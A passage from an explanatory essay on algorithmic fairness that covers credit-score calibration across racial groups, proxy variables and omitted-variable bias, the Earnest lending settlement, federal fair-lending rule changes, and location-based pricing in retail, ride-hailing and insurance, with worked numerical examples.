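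The way the conventional score weights credit files may explain this. FICO says that length of credit history makes up 15% of its score and new credit 10%. In Albanesi and Vamossy's model the shares were 8% and 5%. A young person with a short history and several recent applications loses more points under the conventional weights than the default data justify.

Both studies found that conventional scores are less accurate for minority and low-income people, and that the same inputs matter in each group. They differ on how much a better algorithm can improve predictions from a poor file. Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, who are a selected group, while Albanesi and Vamossy studied anyone with a credit file. Blattner and Nelson's test is cleaner in one respect, because they held the data fixed and changed only how the model was fitted. Albanesi and Vamossy compared their model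 with a commercial product whose inputs are secret and whose makers may restrict it for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as making it easy to explain. Some of their gain may come from lifting those restrictions. Despite the gain, their model was less accurate for every disadvantaged group.

### Same score, different outcomes

AUC measures how well a score ranks people within a group, not whether a score of 650 means the same risk in two groups. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores do mean the same risk across groups, using data on more than 25 million people. They linked credit records to census answers and tax returns to get each person's self-reported race. They recorded the 2016 VantageScore 4.0 of everyone born between 1978 and 1985, then checked who fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next four years.

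By 2020, when the group was aged 35 to 42, 61% of Black people who had scored 650 had fallen behind on payments, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people with the same score. The share was 54% for people whose parents were in the poorest fifth and 43% for those whose parents were in the richest. Credit scores therefore understate the differences in later delinquency between these groups. Bakker and colleagues estimate that taking account of race would widen the gap between average Black and white scores from 100 points to about 130.

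In an appendix, Bakker and colleagues measured the opposite kind of bias by comparing the scores of people with the same outcomes. Among those who never fell 90 days behind on payments between 2016 and 2020, Black people had started with scores 75 points lower on average than white people. Among those who did fall behind, the difference was 39 points. At any given score, though, Black borrowers were more likely than white borrowers to fall behind.

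Both can be true at once. Suppose again that 800 of 1,000 people in A and 600 of 1,000 in B would repay the lender, and that the model's only input is whether an old unpaid phone bill appears in the person's file. Such a bill appears for 75% of the people who would default in each group, but also for 25% of those who would repay in A and 35% of those who would repay in B.

| | Repay in A | Repay in B | Repay in both groups together |
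|---|---|---|---|
| Clean file | 600 of 650 (92%) | 390 of 490 (80%) | 87% |
| Blemished file | 200 of 350 (57%) | 210 of 510 (41%) | 48% |

The lender may not use group membership, so everyone with a clean file scores 87% and everyone with a blemished file scores 48%. At either score, people in B default more often than people in A. Yet among people who repay, only 65% of those in B have the higher score, against 75% of those in A. Raising B's scores would narrow this gap but widen the difference in default rates at each score. Because the groups' overall default rates differ, the impossibility result means that only near-perfect information could remove both disparities.

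The phone bill is realistic, as Bakker and colleagues found that the most common serious delinquencies among young adults were unpaid bills sent to debt collectors, mainly for phones, television and utilities. They also found that the score's understatement was largest for people in their early to mid-twenties. At 25, Black people were on average 23% more likely to fall behind than white people with the same score. This fits the example, since the less a file contains, the closer the score is to the general average. The difference shrank by age 30, as files filled up, and then stayed roughly constant.

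This result may not hold for every type of loan, because the study counts any account 90 days overdue, and somebody who neglects a phone bill may still pay the mortgage. Bakker and colleagues note that a later version of Blattner and Nelson's research found no such miscalibration among mortgage applicants. One possible reason is that mortgage lenders use other information that corrects for the score's errors.

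### Guessing race from postal codes

In 2022, VantageScore's makers found that the score was not biased against any racial or ethnic group. Their data did not include race, so they used the racial make-up of each person's postal code instead. At a given score, delinquency rates were nearly the same across postal codes with different racial make-ups. Bakker and colleagues reproduced this result with their own data, but when they used people's actual race instead of postal codes, delinquency rates at a given score again differed between groups.

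Postal codes hide the difference by mixing the groups. Take two areas, one 60% Black and the other 10% Black, and suppose for simplicity that everyone else is white. At a score of 650, the national rates would imply that 55.4% of people in the first area fall behind and 48.4% in the second. The true difference of 14 points has become 7, because

difference between areas = difference in the Black share × difference between the groups

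If the shares differed by only 20 points, the gap would be less than 3 points, and an analyst might reasonably call the rates equal. Yet the same proxy can estimate typical scores well. Bakker and colleagues used only postal codes where one group was more than 60% of the population and estimated median scores of 602 for Black people and 737 for white people, close to the true 604 and 743. Checking a proxy against average scores therefore does not show that it can detect miscalibration.

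Part of Albanesi and Vamossy's case for better algorithms is weaker when race is measured directly. In their main data, "minority" means living in a postal code where more than half of the population is Black or Hispanic. These borrowers rose by about one percentile when ranked by the new model instead of the credit score. But in the records they matched to mortgage data that include each borrower's race, Black and Hispanic borrowers fell by about one percentile. This is closer to what Fuster and colleagues had found for mortgages with a more flexible model.

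Albanesi and Vamossy attribute the reversal to the sample. Having a mortgage raises a conventional score, and their model gives less weight to the variety of a person's loans, so it tends to rank mortgage holders lower. That may be right, but the two samples also differ in how race was measured, so comparing them cannot show whether the borrowers or the measure of race caused the reversal. The gains for low-income and young borrowers do not depend on the postal-code measure of race. Low-income borrowers gained 4.5 percentiles in the main data and 3.0 among mortgage borrowers, and young borrowers gained 2.3 and 2.4.

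## Proxy variables: inputs that reveal group membership

A proxy variable is an input that carries information about whether a person belongs to a protected group. Postal codes were too crude a proxy for race to show that credit scores mean different things for Black and white borrowers. But a lender's model has many other inputs, and together they can identify a person's group much more reliably.

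American lenders encounter proxies because they may not use certain traits directly. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids them to consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* makes an exception for age, which a statistically sound scoring system may use as long as it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over.

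### Why deleting the trait does not remove it

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 60% of group B and 40% of group A rent their homes. A renter then has a 60% probability of belonging to B, which is only slightly better than chance. Now suppose the lender has ten inputs like this, unrelated to one another within each group. Each trait an applicant has multiplies the odds of belonging to B by 1.5, and each one the applicant lacks divides them by 1.5. An applicant with seven of the ten traits has odds of 1.5⁴, or about five to one, which is an 84% probability of belonging to B.

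If group membership helps to predict repayment, a fitted model will give weight to inputs that reveal it, even though nobody at the lender chose any of these inputs to stand in for race.

### The weight that a proxy picks up

Let y be repayment and x an input, and let a equal 1 for members of B and 0 for members of A. Suppose that, apart from a constant,

y = βx + γa + e

Here β is the difference that x makes among people in the same group, γ is the difference between the groups among people with the same x, and e is everything else, unrelated to x and a. The group is also related to the input. If δ is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of a from x, then, again apart from a constant,

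a = δx + u

where u is the part of a that x does not predict, and so is uncorrelated with x. Substituting this into the first equation gives

y = (β + γδ)x + (γu + e)

Because nothing in the last bracket is correlated with x, a least-squares model without a gives x the weight β + γδ. Statisticians call the extra term, γδ, omitted-variable bias. It is zero if the group adds nothing to the prediction once x is known (γ = 0) or if x is unrelated to the group (δ = 0). Otherwise, leaving a out of the model shifts part of its effect onto x.

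For example, suppose 1,000 of the lender's applicants live in a district by the river, 800 of them from B and 200 from A. The other 1,000 live elsewhere, 200 from B and 800 from A. The share of B is 80% in the district and 20% outside it, so δ = 0.6. Suppose also that 80% of A and 60% of B would repay wherever they live. Then β = 0 and γ = −0.2, and a model that uses the address but not the group gives a river address the weight

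0 + (−0.2 × 0.6) = −0.12

Counting people gives the same answer, since 64% of applicants in the district would repay, against 76% elsewhere. With a cut-off of 65%, the lender refuses everyone in the district, including 200 members of A who have an 80% chance of repaying. It lends to 200 members of B who live elsewhere and have a 60% chance of repaying.

The lender could delete the address too. The weights on the remaining inputs would then change, and any inputs related to the group would supply part of the information the address had provided. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that removing the obvious proxies from a machine-learning model leads it to use less obvious ones. They think this is virtually inevitable whenever a forbidden trait helps to predict the outcome and no permitted input captures the same information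 more directly.

### Three explanations for one weight

The lender can't tell from the weight of −0.12 why a river address lowers the score. The address might only reveal the group, as in the example. Or living there, which is more common among B's members, might itself make people less likely to repay, perhaps because floods damage their homes and cars. Both could also be true. The table gives repayment rates that would produce the same weight in each case.

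| Why the address predicts repayment | A, elsewhere | A, river district | B, elsewhere | B, river district | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It only reveals the group | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.20 |
| Flooding makes people default | 76% | 64% | 76% | 64% | −0.12 | 0 |
| Both | 78% | 72% | 68% | 62% | −0.06 | −0.10 |

In every row, 64% of all applicants in the district and 76% of those elsewhere would repay, so a lender with no record of group membership would see the same data in each case.

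Prince and Schwarcz use this distinction to define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that is useful to the firm at least partly because it burdens a protected group more. The lender's use of the address meets this definition in the first and last rows of the table. If flooding is the whole explanation, the practice still has a disparate impact, but it isn't proxy discrimination.

Their main illustration is a life insurer whose model sets higher prices for members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to testing for BRCA gene variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Membership predicts claims because people with a family history of these cancers are more likely to join. The insurer is therefore using membership as a proxy for genetic risk, perhaps without knowing it, but probably not as a proxy for race, even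 though most of the customers who pay the higher price are Black.

The insurer would check by adding the forbidden trait to the model. With genetic risk included, membership of the Facebook group would probably stop predicting claims. With race included instead, membership would predict claims as well as before. At the lender, adding the applicant's group to the model would change the weight on the address from −0.12 to 0, leave it at −0.12, or change it to −0.06, depending on the row.

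The result depends on what else the lender has recorded, because γ is rarely the effect of race itself. If B's members repay less often because they earn less, and the files contain no wages, γ reflects the difference in wages. Adding each applicant's wage would shrink γ, and the address would lose the weight it had gained from it. Johnson, Foster and Stine (2016) observe in *Impartial Predictive Modeling and the Use of Proxy Variables* that the line between explainable differences and discrimination depends on the role that proxy variables play.

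### Taking out the group's share

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, turn the check into a scoring method. The analyst first fits the model with every input, including the forbidden trait, so that each permitted input gets only its own weight, β. When scoring applicants, the analyst replaces each applicant's group value with the population average. Half of the lender's applicants belong to B, so everybody gets a = 0.5.

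| Why the address predicts repayment | Model without the group (elsewhere / river district) | Model without the group or the address | Pope and Sydnor's method (elsewhere / river district) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It only reveals the group | 76% / 64% | 70% | 70% / 70% |
| Flooding makes people default | 76% / 64% | 70% | 76% / 64% |
| Both | 76% / 64% | 70% | 73% / 67% |

With the 65% cut-off, the lender refuses the whole district in every case if it uses the model without the group. If it uses Pope and Sydnor's method, it refuses the district only when flooding is the full explanation. A ban on addresses would stop the lender from using real information about floods, which is why Pope and Sydnor say their method keeps more accuracy than excluding contentious inputs.

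The drawback is that the scores are no longer calibrated within each group. In the first row, everyone scores 70%, although 80% of A and 60% of B would repay. If the lender accepted all 1,000 people in B, it would expect 300 defaults and get 400. The predicted total across both groups would be right, so A's borrowers would in effect cover some of the cost of lending to B.

The lender also needs to know each past borrower's group and use that information to fit the model. No applicant's score would depend on race, but this might still count as considering race "in any aspect of a credit transaction," so a cautious lender would ask its lawyers before trying it.

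### Does machine learning work by guessing race?

A simple model gives each input a fixed weight. More flexible models can also learn curved relationships and combinations of inputs, so they should be better at working out a person's group. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal*, studied how much this ability contributes to the effect of machine learning on American mortgages. They distinguish two ways a better model can shift credit between groups: flexibility, where it captures the relationship between the inputs and default more accurately, and triangulation, where it combines permitted inputs to reconstruct an excluded trait such as race.

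Researchers matched the records that mortgage lenders must file, which include applicants' race, with data on whether borrowers later fell behind. They then predicted default with a traditional logistic regression and with machine-learning models. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated credit market where lenders set interest rates from these predictions, machine learning increased the differences in rates between groups and within them. The researchers attribute these changes primarily to the greater flexibility of the machine-learning models.

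A more flexible model can hurt a group without revealing who belongs to it. Suppose that people with no late payments on file repay 90% of the time, those with one late payment 80%, and those with two 40%, and that these rates are the same in groups A and B. With equal numbers of people in each class, a straight-line model predicts 95%, 70% and 45%, while a flexible model predicts the true rates. Switching to the flexible model raises the scores of people with one late payment by ten points and lowers everyone else's by five. If the people with one late payment are mostly from A, group A gains on average and group B loses, although race adds nothing to the prediction.

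In that case γ is zero, so Pope and Sydnor's method would change nothing. Deleting inputs that correlate with race would only make the model worse. But a mortgage file holds fairly conventional information about income, debts and the property. A lender that also used shopping records or phone data would have more information for guessing race, so the split between flexibility and triangulation could be quite different.

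### Should the model have the trait?

Some researchers conclude that lenders should stop trying to hide group membership from the model. In *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan argue that a firm should build the most accurate model it can, including race as an input if that helps, and pursue fairness only when it chooses the cut-offs. In their example, which predicts the performance of American college students, including race could improve both the academic results of the students admitted and the representation of Black students.

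For example, for the lender whose applicants had changed jobs, a model that included group membership would accept the more reliable half of group B, which the single model rejected. Xiang (2022) likewise treats the use of protected traits or proxies as a technical necessity, and describes the traits as context for the other inputs.

But including the trait can also hurt the disadvantaged group. In the first row of the river-district tables, a model that included the group would give everyone in B a score of 60%, and the lender would refuse them all. Bakker and colleagues similarly estimate that taking account of race would widen the gap between average Black and white credit scores. The 2018 proposal addresses this with separate cut-offs, but American lenders are not allowed to set cut-offs by race. A lender that followed only the first half of the proposal, by including the trait, could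 therefore leave B worse off.

In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis simulated algorithmic pricing on mortgage data and found that checking a model's inputs is not enough to tell whether it discriminates. Information about race is spread across so many inputs that removing a few does not remove it, and including protected traits can reduce disparities. She therefore wants regulators to examine a model's effects on borrowers instead of its inputs.

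The case for keeping proxies is stronger when a person makes the final decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* is a theoretical study of a decision-maker who has biased beliefs but responds rationally to predictions. Its 2021 version concludes that excluding close proxies may hurt efforts to reduce disparities if the predictions then contain less information about true differences between groups. Suppose that, among applicants with a certain file, 80% of group A and 75% of group B would repay, but a loan officer wrongly believes the difference is 20 points. If the model gives her only the average, 77.5%, she'll adjust it to 87.5% for A and 67.5% for B, and with a 70% cut-off she'll refuse B's applicants. If it gives her a separate figure for each group, she can see her mistake and will accept applicants from both.

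Prince and Schwarcz object to proxies even in accurate models, since some laws forbid the use of a trait precisely because it is predictive. American health insurers may not charge people more for a genetic risk, however well it forecasts claims, because the law aims to share the cost of illness. Such laws can also aim to limit the effects of past discrimination, avoid stereotypes, and avoid discouraging useful behaviour. For example, someone who suspects that joining a patients' group will raise her premium may decide not to join. An insurer that learns of a genetic risk through a proxy defeats the law as thoroughly as one that asks for a genetic test.

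The disagreement therefore depends largely on the purpose of the ban. If lawmakers want to prevent mistakes about B's members, more information can help, possibly including the trait itself. If they want to stop firms from acting on a real statistical difference, a more accurate model makes the problem worse.

The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Prince and Schwarcz also say that banning obvious proxies doesn't work, and that traditional disparate-impact liability doesn't either. They suggest that regulators might require firms to collect data on protected traits and use models that isolate the predictive power of permitted inputs, as Pope and Sydnor's method does. Their other proposals include allowing firms to use only approved inputs, or only those with a potential causal connection to the outcome. Under the last proposal, a lender could probably use the river address if it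 could cite the floods.

### Earnest and the college default rate

A July 2025 settlement in Massachusetts shows how a proxy can work alongside other sources of bias. Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans, denied the state's allegations and settled without admitting any of them. The allegations appear in the settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office.

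The US Department of Education publishes each college's cohort default rate, the average rate of loan default associated with that college. Until September 13, 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans converted this rate into points that counted towards an applicant's score. Higher scores earned better terms. The Attorney General's Office alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be penalised, in both approvals and loan terms. The settlement gives no figures for the difference.

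This model was a scorecard. Earnest's staff had chosen the inputs and weights they thought would predict default, instead of fitting the model to repayment data. The office alleged that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking whether the inputs were predictive, and had not tested the model for disparate impact.

The college default rate could belong in any row of the river-district table. Some colleges may leave graduates with poor job prospects, which would make default more likely regardless of who attended. The rate may also be high because a college's students come from families with little money to fall back on, in which case it partly reveals who the students are. Either way, a reliable borrower loses points because other people from the same college defaulted.

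Staff judgement also led to differences in outcomes. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to approve exceptions to the model's recommendations, but until 2018 ordinary underwriters could overrule the model on approval and price. They had a five-page list of factors to consider and no written guidance on how to weigh them. For example, they could offer a discount to somebody at a top law firm, on the theory that certain careers and degrees predicted a high income. The office alleged that some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes, and cited internal messages in which staff discussed individual underwriters' biases.

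Earnest began offering new student loans in 2019. According to the office, it designed the model for these loans at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. The label was therefore a past decision, as at Amazon, rather than repayment. A lender that does this can bring back the effect of an input it has deleted, because the old decisions reflect that input and the new model will be fitted to reproduce them from other inputs.

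Earnest also had knockout rules that rejected applicants automatically. Until June 30, 2023, one rule rejected anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder before they could submit a full application. Regulation B allows lenders to consider immigration status, and refusing someone for not being a citizen is not automatically discrimination by national origin. The office objected that Earnest applied the rule without assessing whether the applicant could repay, and that this created a risk of disparate outcomes by national origin.

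Applicants would have had trouble discovering this. Lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal, and Earnest's staff picked them from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out education inputs that the models used, so staff chose another reason.

Earnest paid $2.5 million and agreed not to use the college default rate or a college's rank in any current or future model. The ban does not cover degree type, which the office had also listed among the models' inputs. If Prince and Schwarcz are right that models find replacements for banned inputs, the more useful term requires Earnest to test its models and knockout rules for fair lending every year, and to retest a model after certain events, such as an update.

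### Language models as underwriters

A lender can now ask a general-purpose language model to assess an application instead of fitting its own model. Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang (2024) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They varied the applicant's race and credit score on real mortgage applications and asked models from three leading developers for a decision and an interest rate. The models recommended more refusals and higher rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gaps were largest for people with low credit scores and for riskier loans. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

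These models are several generations old, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about the systems available in late 2026. The method is still useful because a lender can easily submit the same file twice, changing only the applicant's race.

Such a test measures the response to race itself, but a lender would normally leave race out of the file and keep names, colleges and addresses. Islev and colleagues found that the text of university applications revealed the applicant's gender even without a gender field, which suggests that these details would often reveal race. The lender could also vary the address, but the result would be harder to interpret. A lower score for an address near a river might reflect what the model has learned about floods, about the people who live there, or about both. The lender cannot refit a commercial language model with the group included to find out which.

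### Federal policy in late 2026

Federal consumer credit rules no longer cover most of the proxies described here. From 1977, Regulation B included an "effects test", another name for disparate impact (National Consumer Law Center, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, 2026). The CFPB kept the test when it took over the regulation in 2011, and an earlier CFPB bulletin confirmed that disparate impact still applied to its supervision and enforcement.

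In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB proposed amending Regulation B that November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It adopted the proposal unchanged, and since July 2026 the regulation has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test.

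Besides its reading of the statute, the CFPB gave two practical reasons. It was concerned that lenders afraid of liability would consider race and other forbidden traits when designing their policies. It also thought that uncertainty about the effect on protected groups might deter lenders from innovating or cutting costs. Many opponents replied that disparate impact matters more as lenders adopt complex technology. This is close to Prince and Schwarcz's concern, because a firm whose model has found a proxy by itself may have no discriminatory intent to prove.

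Because the rule forbids only the intentional use of proxies, the lender could now reject everyone in the river district even if the address only reveals the group, as long as it did not mean to disadvantage B. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which had been a lawful way for a lender to offer credit to a group that its ordinary standards would mostly refuse. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* describes this restriction as limiting lenders' ability to target customers by characteristics such as race or sex.

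Courts may not accept the CFPB's interpretation. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is unclear whether they will, and the lawsuit filed in October may test the interpretation.

States can still act under their own laws. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest's use of the college default rate violated the federal credit act, a kind of claim the CFPB now rejects. It also alleged that the practice was unfair and deceptive under the state's consumer-protection law. That second claim does not depend on the CFPB's reading of the federal statute, but no court ruled on it because Earnest settled.

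## Pricing: how accurate predictions produce unequal prices

A shop can charge one group more without misjudging anyone, unlike a lender that refuses a whole district and so misjudges the reliable borrowers who live there. The shop's model predicts how many customers will buy at each price, and the customers who will accept a high price may belong mostly to one group.

### A price model that makes no errors

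Suppose an online shop sells a kettle that costs it $10, delivery included. At a price of p dollars, 100 − 4p of every 100 customers who live near a rival shop buy the kettle, and 100 − 2.5p of every 100 who live far from one. At $20, that is 20 buyers near a rival and 50 far from one. Fewer customers near a rival buy because they can easily go there instead.

Write demand as a − kp and unit cost as c. The shop's profit is

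(p − c)(a − kp)

Raising the price by a dollar earns one more dollar from each of the a − kp buyers, but it drives away k of them, each worth p − c. The best price is the one at which the gain and the loss are equal:

a − kp = k(p − c), so p = (a/k + c)/2

The best price is halfway between the unit cost, $10, and a/k, the lowest price at which nobody buys. Near a rival, nobody buys at $25, so the best price is (25 + 10)/2 = $17.50. Far from a rival, nobody buys at $40, so the best price is (40 + 10)/2 = $25.

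| | Near a rival | Far from a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Best price | $17.50 | $25.00 |
| Buyers per 100 customers | 30 | 37.5 |
| Profit per 100 customers | $225 | $562.50 |

Now suppose that 20% of group A and 60% of group B live far from a rival. The average price the shop offers is

- A: 0.8 × 17.50 + 0.2 × 25 = $19
- B: 0.4 × 17.50 + 0.6 × 25 = $22

The shop holds no data on group membership, and its forecasts are exactly right. Members of A and B who live in the same area see the same price and buy at the same rate, so comparing forecasts with sales would reveal nothing wrong. Adding group membership to the model would not change any price, so distance is not acting as a proxy for it. B's members also do not cost more to serve. A lender can say that a higher interest rate covers a higher risk of default, but the shop's extra $3 comes entirely from B's members having fewer places to buy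 a kettle.

A less accurate model would produce more equal prices. If the shop had no location data and had equal numbers of customers from A and B, it would know only the average demand, 100 − 3.4p, and charge everybody $19.71. Its profit per 100 customers would be about $320, compared with $360 under two prices. Better data therefore raises profit by 12% and creates the price gap between the groups.

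### Prices that differ between neighbourhoods

Staples, the office-supplies chain, seems to have used a rule much like the kettle shop's. *Websites Vary Prices, Deals Based on Users' Information* (Valentino-DeVries, Singer-Vine and Soltani, 2012), a Wall Street Journal investigation, found that its website offered a stapler to one customer for $15.79 and to another, a few miles away, for $14.29. The reporters simulated visits from postal codes across the country and found that the price depended mainly on the distance to a rival OfficeMax or Office Depot store. Customers within about 20 miles of one usually saw the discount.

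The average income was roughly $59,900 in the postal codes that mostly saw discounts and $48,700 in those that mostly saw high prices. The reporters thought this was probably an unintended side effect of competing with rivals. Staples said its prices varied for several reasons, including the cost of doing business. Under the price formula, which assumes straight-line demand, the best price moves by only half of any change in unit cost. Costs alone would therefore explain a $1.50 gap only if the stapler cost Staples $3 more to supply in the high-price areas, which is a lot for a $15 stapler.

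Prices based on location can also differ by race. In 2015, ProPublica reported that The Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online tutoring, depending on the customer's postal code. Asian Americans were almost twice as likely as other people to get a higher price.

### Ride-hailing fares in Chicago

Ride-hailing companies price each trip using its length, its duration and the balance between riders and available drivers. Chicago requires them to publish anonymised trip records, which made a much larger study possible. *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms* (Pandey and Caliskan, 2021) analysed about 68 million trips made between November 2018 and September 2019, after dropping shared rides and incomplete records from an initial 100.7 million. It calculated the average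 fare per mile for each census tract, an area of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 people, and compared it with census data on the residents.

Pandey and Caliskan measured the difference in fares as an effect size. At a threshold of 20%, for example, they compared tracts where fewer than 20% of residents are non-white with those where more are, dividing the difference in average fare per mile by the standard deviation of fares. They repeated this at every possible threshold and combined the effect sizes into a weighted average. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table gives their results for the neighbourhood where the trip ended.

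| Neighbourhoods with more residents who are | Ride-hailing fare per mile | Taxi fare per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white | Higher by 0.32 | No significant difference |
| Below the poverty line | Higher by 0.28 | No significant difference |
| Older than 40 | Lower by 0.69 | Lower by 0.52 |
| Educated to high school level or less | No significant difference | Lower by 0.41 |
| Not US citizens | No significant difference | No significant difference |

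The effects for race and poverty are small by the usual convention, and even smaller (0.22 and 0.19) for the neighbourhood where the trip began. The taxi comparison suggests that something about ride-hailing prices matters, but the taxi records are weaker evidence. They covered fewer tracts, and Pandey and Caliskan had to remove outliers from the fares that companies reported, including one of about $90,000 per mile.

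Fares were generally higher where there were more trips, but non-white and poor neighbourhoods had higher fares despite having fewer trips, so high demand doesn't explain the pattern. Pandey and Caliskan suggest other reasons. Trips to non-white and poor neighbourhoods took longer per mile, by 0.31 and 0.25 standard deviations respectively, a gap about as large as the difference in fares. Drivers may also be scarce there, because some avoid areas they consider dangerous and the companies pay bonuses that draw drivers to other parts of the city. One driver told the researchers that low-income areas "surged" when bonuses were available nearby, meaning that the algorithm raised fares because few drivers were left. An earlier experiment in Boston found that drivers cancelled on riders with African-American names more than twice as often as on riders with white-sounding names. If drivers' prejudice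 reduces supply in a neighbourhood, an accurate pricing algorithm will raise fares there.

Trip length could matter too. If a fare consists of a fixed $3 plus $1 a mile, a two-mile trip costs $2.50 a mile and a ten-mile trip costs $1.30 a mile, even though the company uses the same formula for both riders.

Uber told Block Club Chicago, a local news site, that correlation is not causation and that the analysis may have missed relevant factors such as land use, the purpose of the trip and the time of day. Lyft called an earlier version of the study "deeply flawed" and said that race played no part in its prices. Pandey and Caliskan agreed that their findings cannot directly show causes. They claim that the fares have a disparate impact, in the loose sense used in computer science.

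Even that claim is about places, since the records contain nothing about riders. Block Club Chicago's own example was a woman who lives on the North Side but travels for work to schools on the South and West Sides, where even short trips cost $20 to $30. Her employer pays the higher fares.

Suppose 1,000 trips end in a mostly non-white neighbourhood at $3 a mile and 1,000 end in a mostly white one at $2.50. If non-white riders take 800 of the first set and 200 of the second, they pay 30 cents a mile more than white riders on average. If white visitors instead take 700 of the first set, and the second set is unchanged, the difference falls to 7 cents. The Chicago data would be identical in both cases. To measure what individuals pay, a researcher would need data on riders' own characteristics, or pairs of different riders who request the same trip at the same moment.

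### Car insurance at equal risk

Insurance is a harder case because some customers cost more to insure than others. A higher premium in one neighbourhood may only reflect more accidents. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2017) tried to rule out this explanation in *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas With the Same Risk*, an investigation by ProPublica and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports.

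In a 2017 investigation, ProPublica and Consumer Reports collected car insurance premiums for the same imaginary customer, a 30-year-old woman with a clean driving record, in postal codes across California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas. They compared each premium with the average amount that insurers paid out on claims in that postal code. In Illinois, 33 of the 34 companies charged at least 10% more, on average, in minority postal codes than in white ones with similar payouts. Some large insurers charged as much as 30% more. The differences were smaller in California, which regulates premiums more strictly, but they still exceeded 10% at eight companies.

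The industry objected that insurers do not collect data on race. That would rule out using race directly, but the kettle shop has no data on race either. A better objection is that one company's customers in a postal code may have more accidents than the average driver there. This could explain a gap at a single insurer, but is less convincing when nearly every insurer in the state has a gap in the same direction.

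The study doesn't show why insurers charge extra in these postal codes. They may be overestimating risk, perhaps because they have few customers in some of the codes and use estimates from the surrounding area. Or their forecasts may be right, and they may be charging more where fewer people shop around, as the kettle shop does. A regulator could correct the first problem by requiring better risk estimates, but that wouldn't fix the second.

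### Prices that vary without a known pattern

Much of the recent debate concerns personalised pricing, also called surveillance pricing, in which a firm uses data about a person to decide what price to show them. The evidence that these prices can vary is much stronger than the evidence that any group pays more.

In July 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 5–0 to demand information from eight companies that help other firms set prices or target customers. *FTC Surveillance Pricing Study*, published on January 17, 2025, presents the staff's initial findings on the personal data that such companies can use to set individual prices. The data included a person's location, browsing history, mouse movements on a web page and goods left in an online basket. The companies had at least 250 clients, including grocery and clothing shops.

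The FTC staff described what the tools can do but did not measure how much more anyone had paid. They illustrated the possible effects with invented examples, such as a shop that identifies a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the FTC has never released a full report, and its current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, criticised the early publication of these findings when he was a minority commissioner.

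In 2025, Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative asked 437 volunteers in four cities to add the same products to their baskets at the same time on Instacart, a grocery-delivery service. About three quarters of the products appeared at more than one price, and the highest price for an item was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said that retailers were running random tests to understand what customers preferred, and that the tests used no personal data. The company ended the tests after customers objected.

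If the prices really were random, members of A and B would have seen the same prices on average. But firms also use random tests to learn their demand curves. If the kettle shop shows half of its customers near a rival a price of $17.50 and the other half $20, it will sell 30 kettles per 100 customers at the lower price and 20 at the higher. It loses 4 sales per 100 customers for each extra dollar, so k = 4. Although the test treats the groups equally, the prices the shop sets afterwards differ between them.

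Tests have also found prices that vary with a shopper's location. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) describes an investigation in which Target's app showed the same television for $499 or $599 depending on whether the shopper was inside or outside the store. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes a San Francisco reporter's test that found hotel websites listed lower prices for the same New York rooms when the browser appeared to be in Phoenix or the Midwest.

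The table separates the two kinds of evidence.

| Case | Did prices vary? | Did the researchers find a difference between groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Staples | Yes, with distance from a rival | Yes, by the average income of the postal code |
| The Princeton Review | Yes, by postal code | Yes, for Asian Americans |
| Chicago ride-hailing | Yes, by trip | Yes, by the race and poverty of the neighbourhood, not of the rider |
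| Car insurance | Yes, by postal code | Yes, by the race of the neighbourhood, at similar average payouts |
| FTC findings, 2025 | The tools make it possible | Not measured |
| Instacart tests | Yes, between shoppers at the same moment | Not measured |
| Target and hotel websites | Yes, by the shopper's location | Not measured |

In every case with a measured difference between groups, the price depended on a place or a trip and required no profile of the individual customer.

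### Can personalised prices help poorer buyers?

People with less money are often more sensitive to price, so a firm that can identify them may offer them a lower price. Suppose the kettle shop's two demand curves describe different people, with 100 − 4p for poor customers and 100 − 2.5p for rich ones, and 60% of customers are poor. The shop then charges the poor $17.50 and the rich $25. A law requiring one price would raise the price for poor customers to $19.71, and about 21 of every 100 of them would buy instead of 30.

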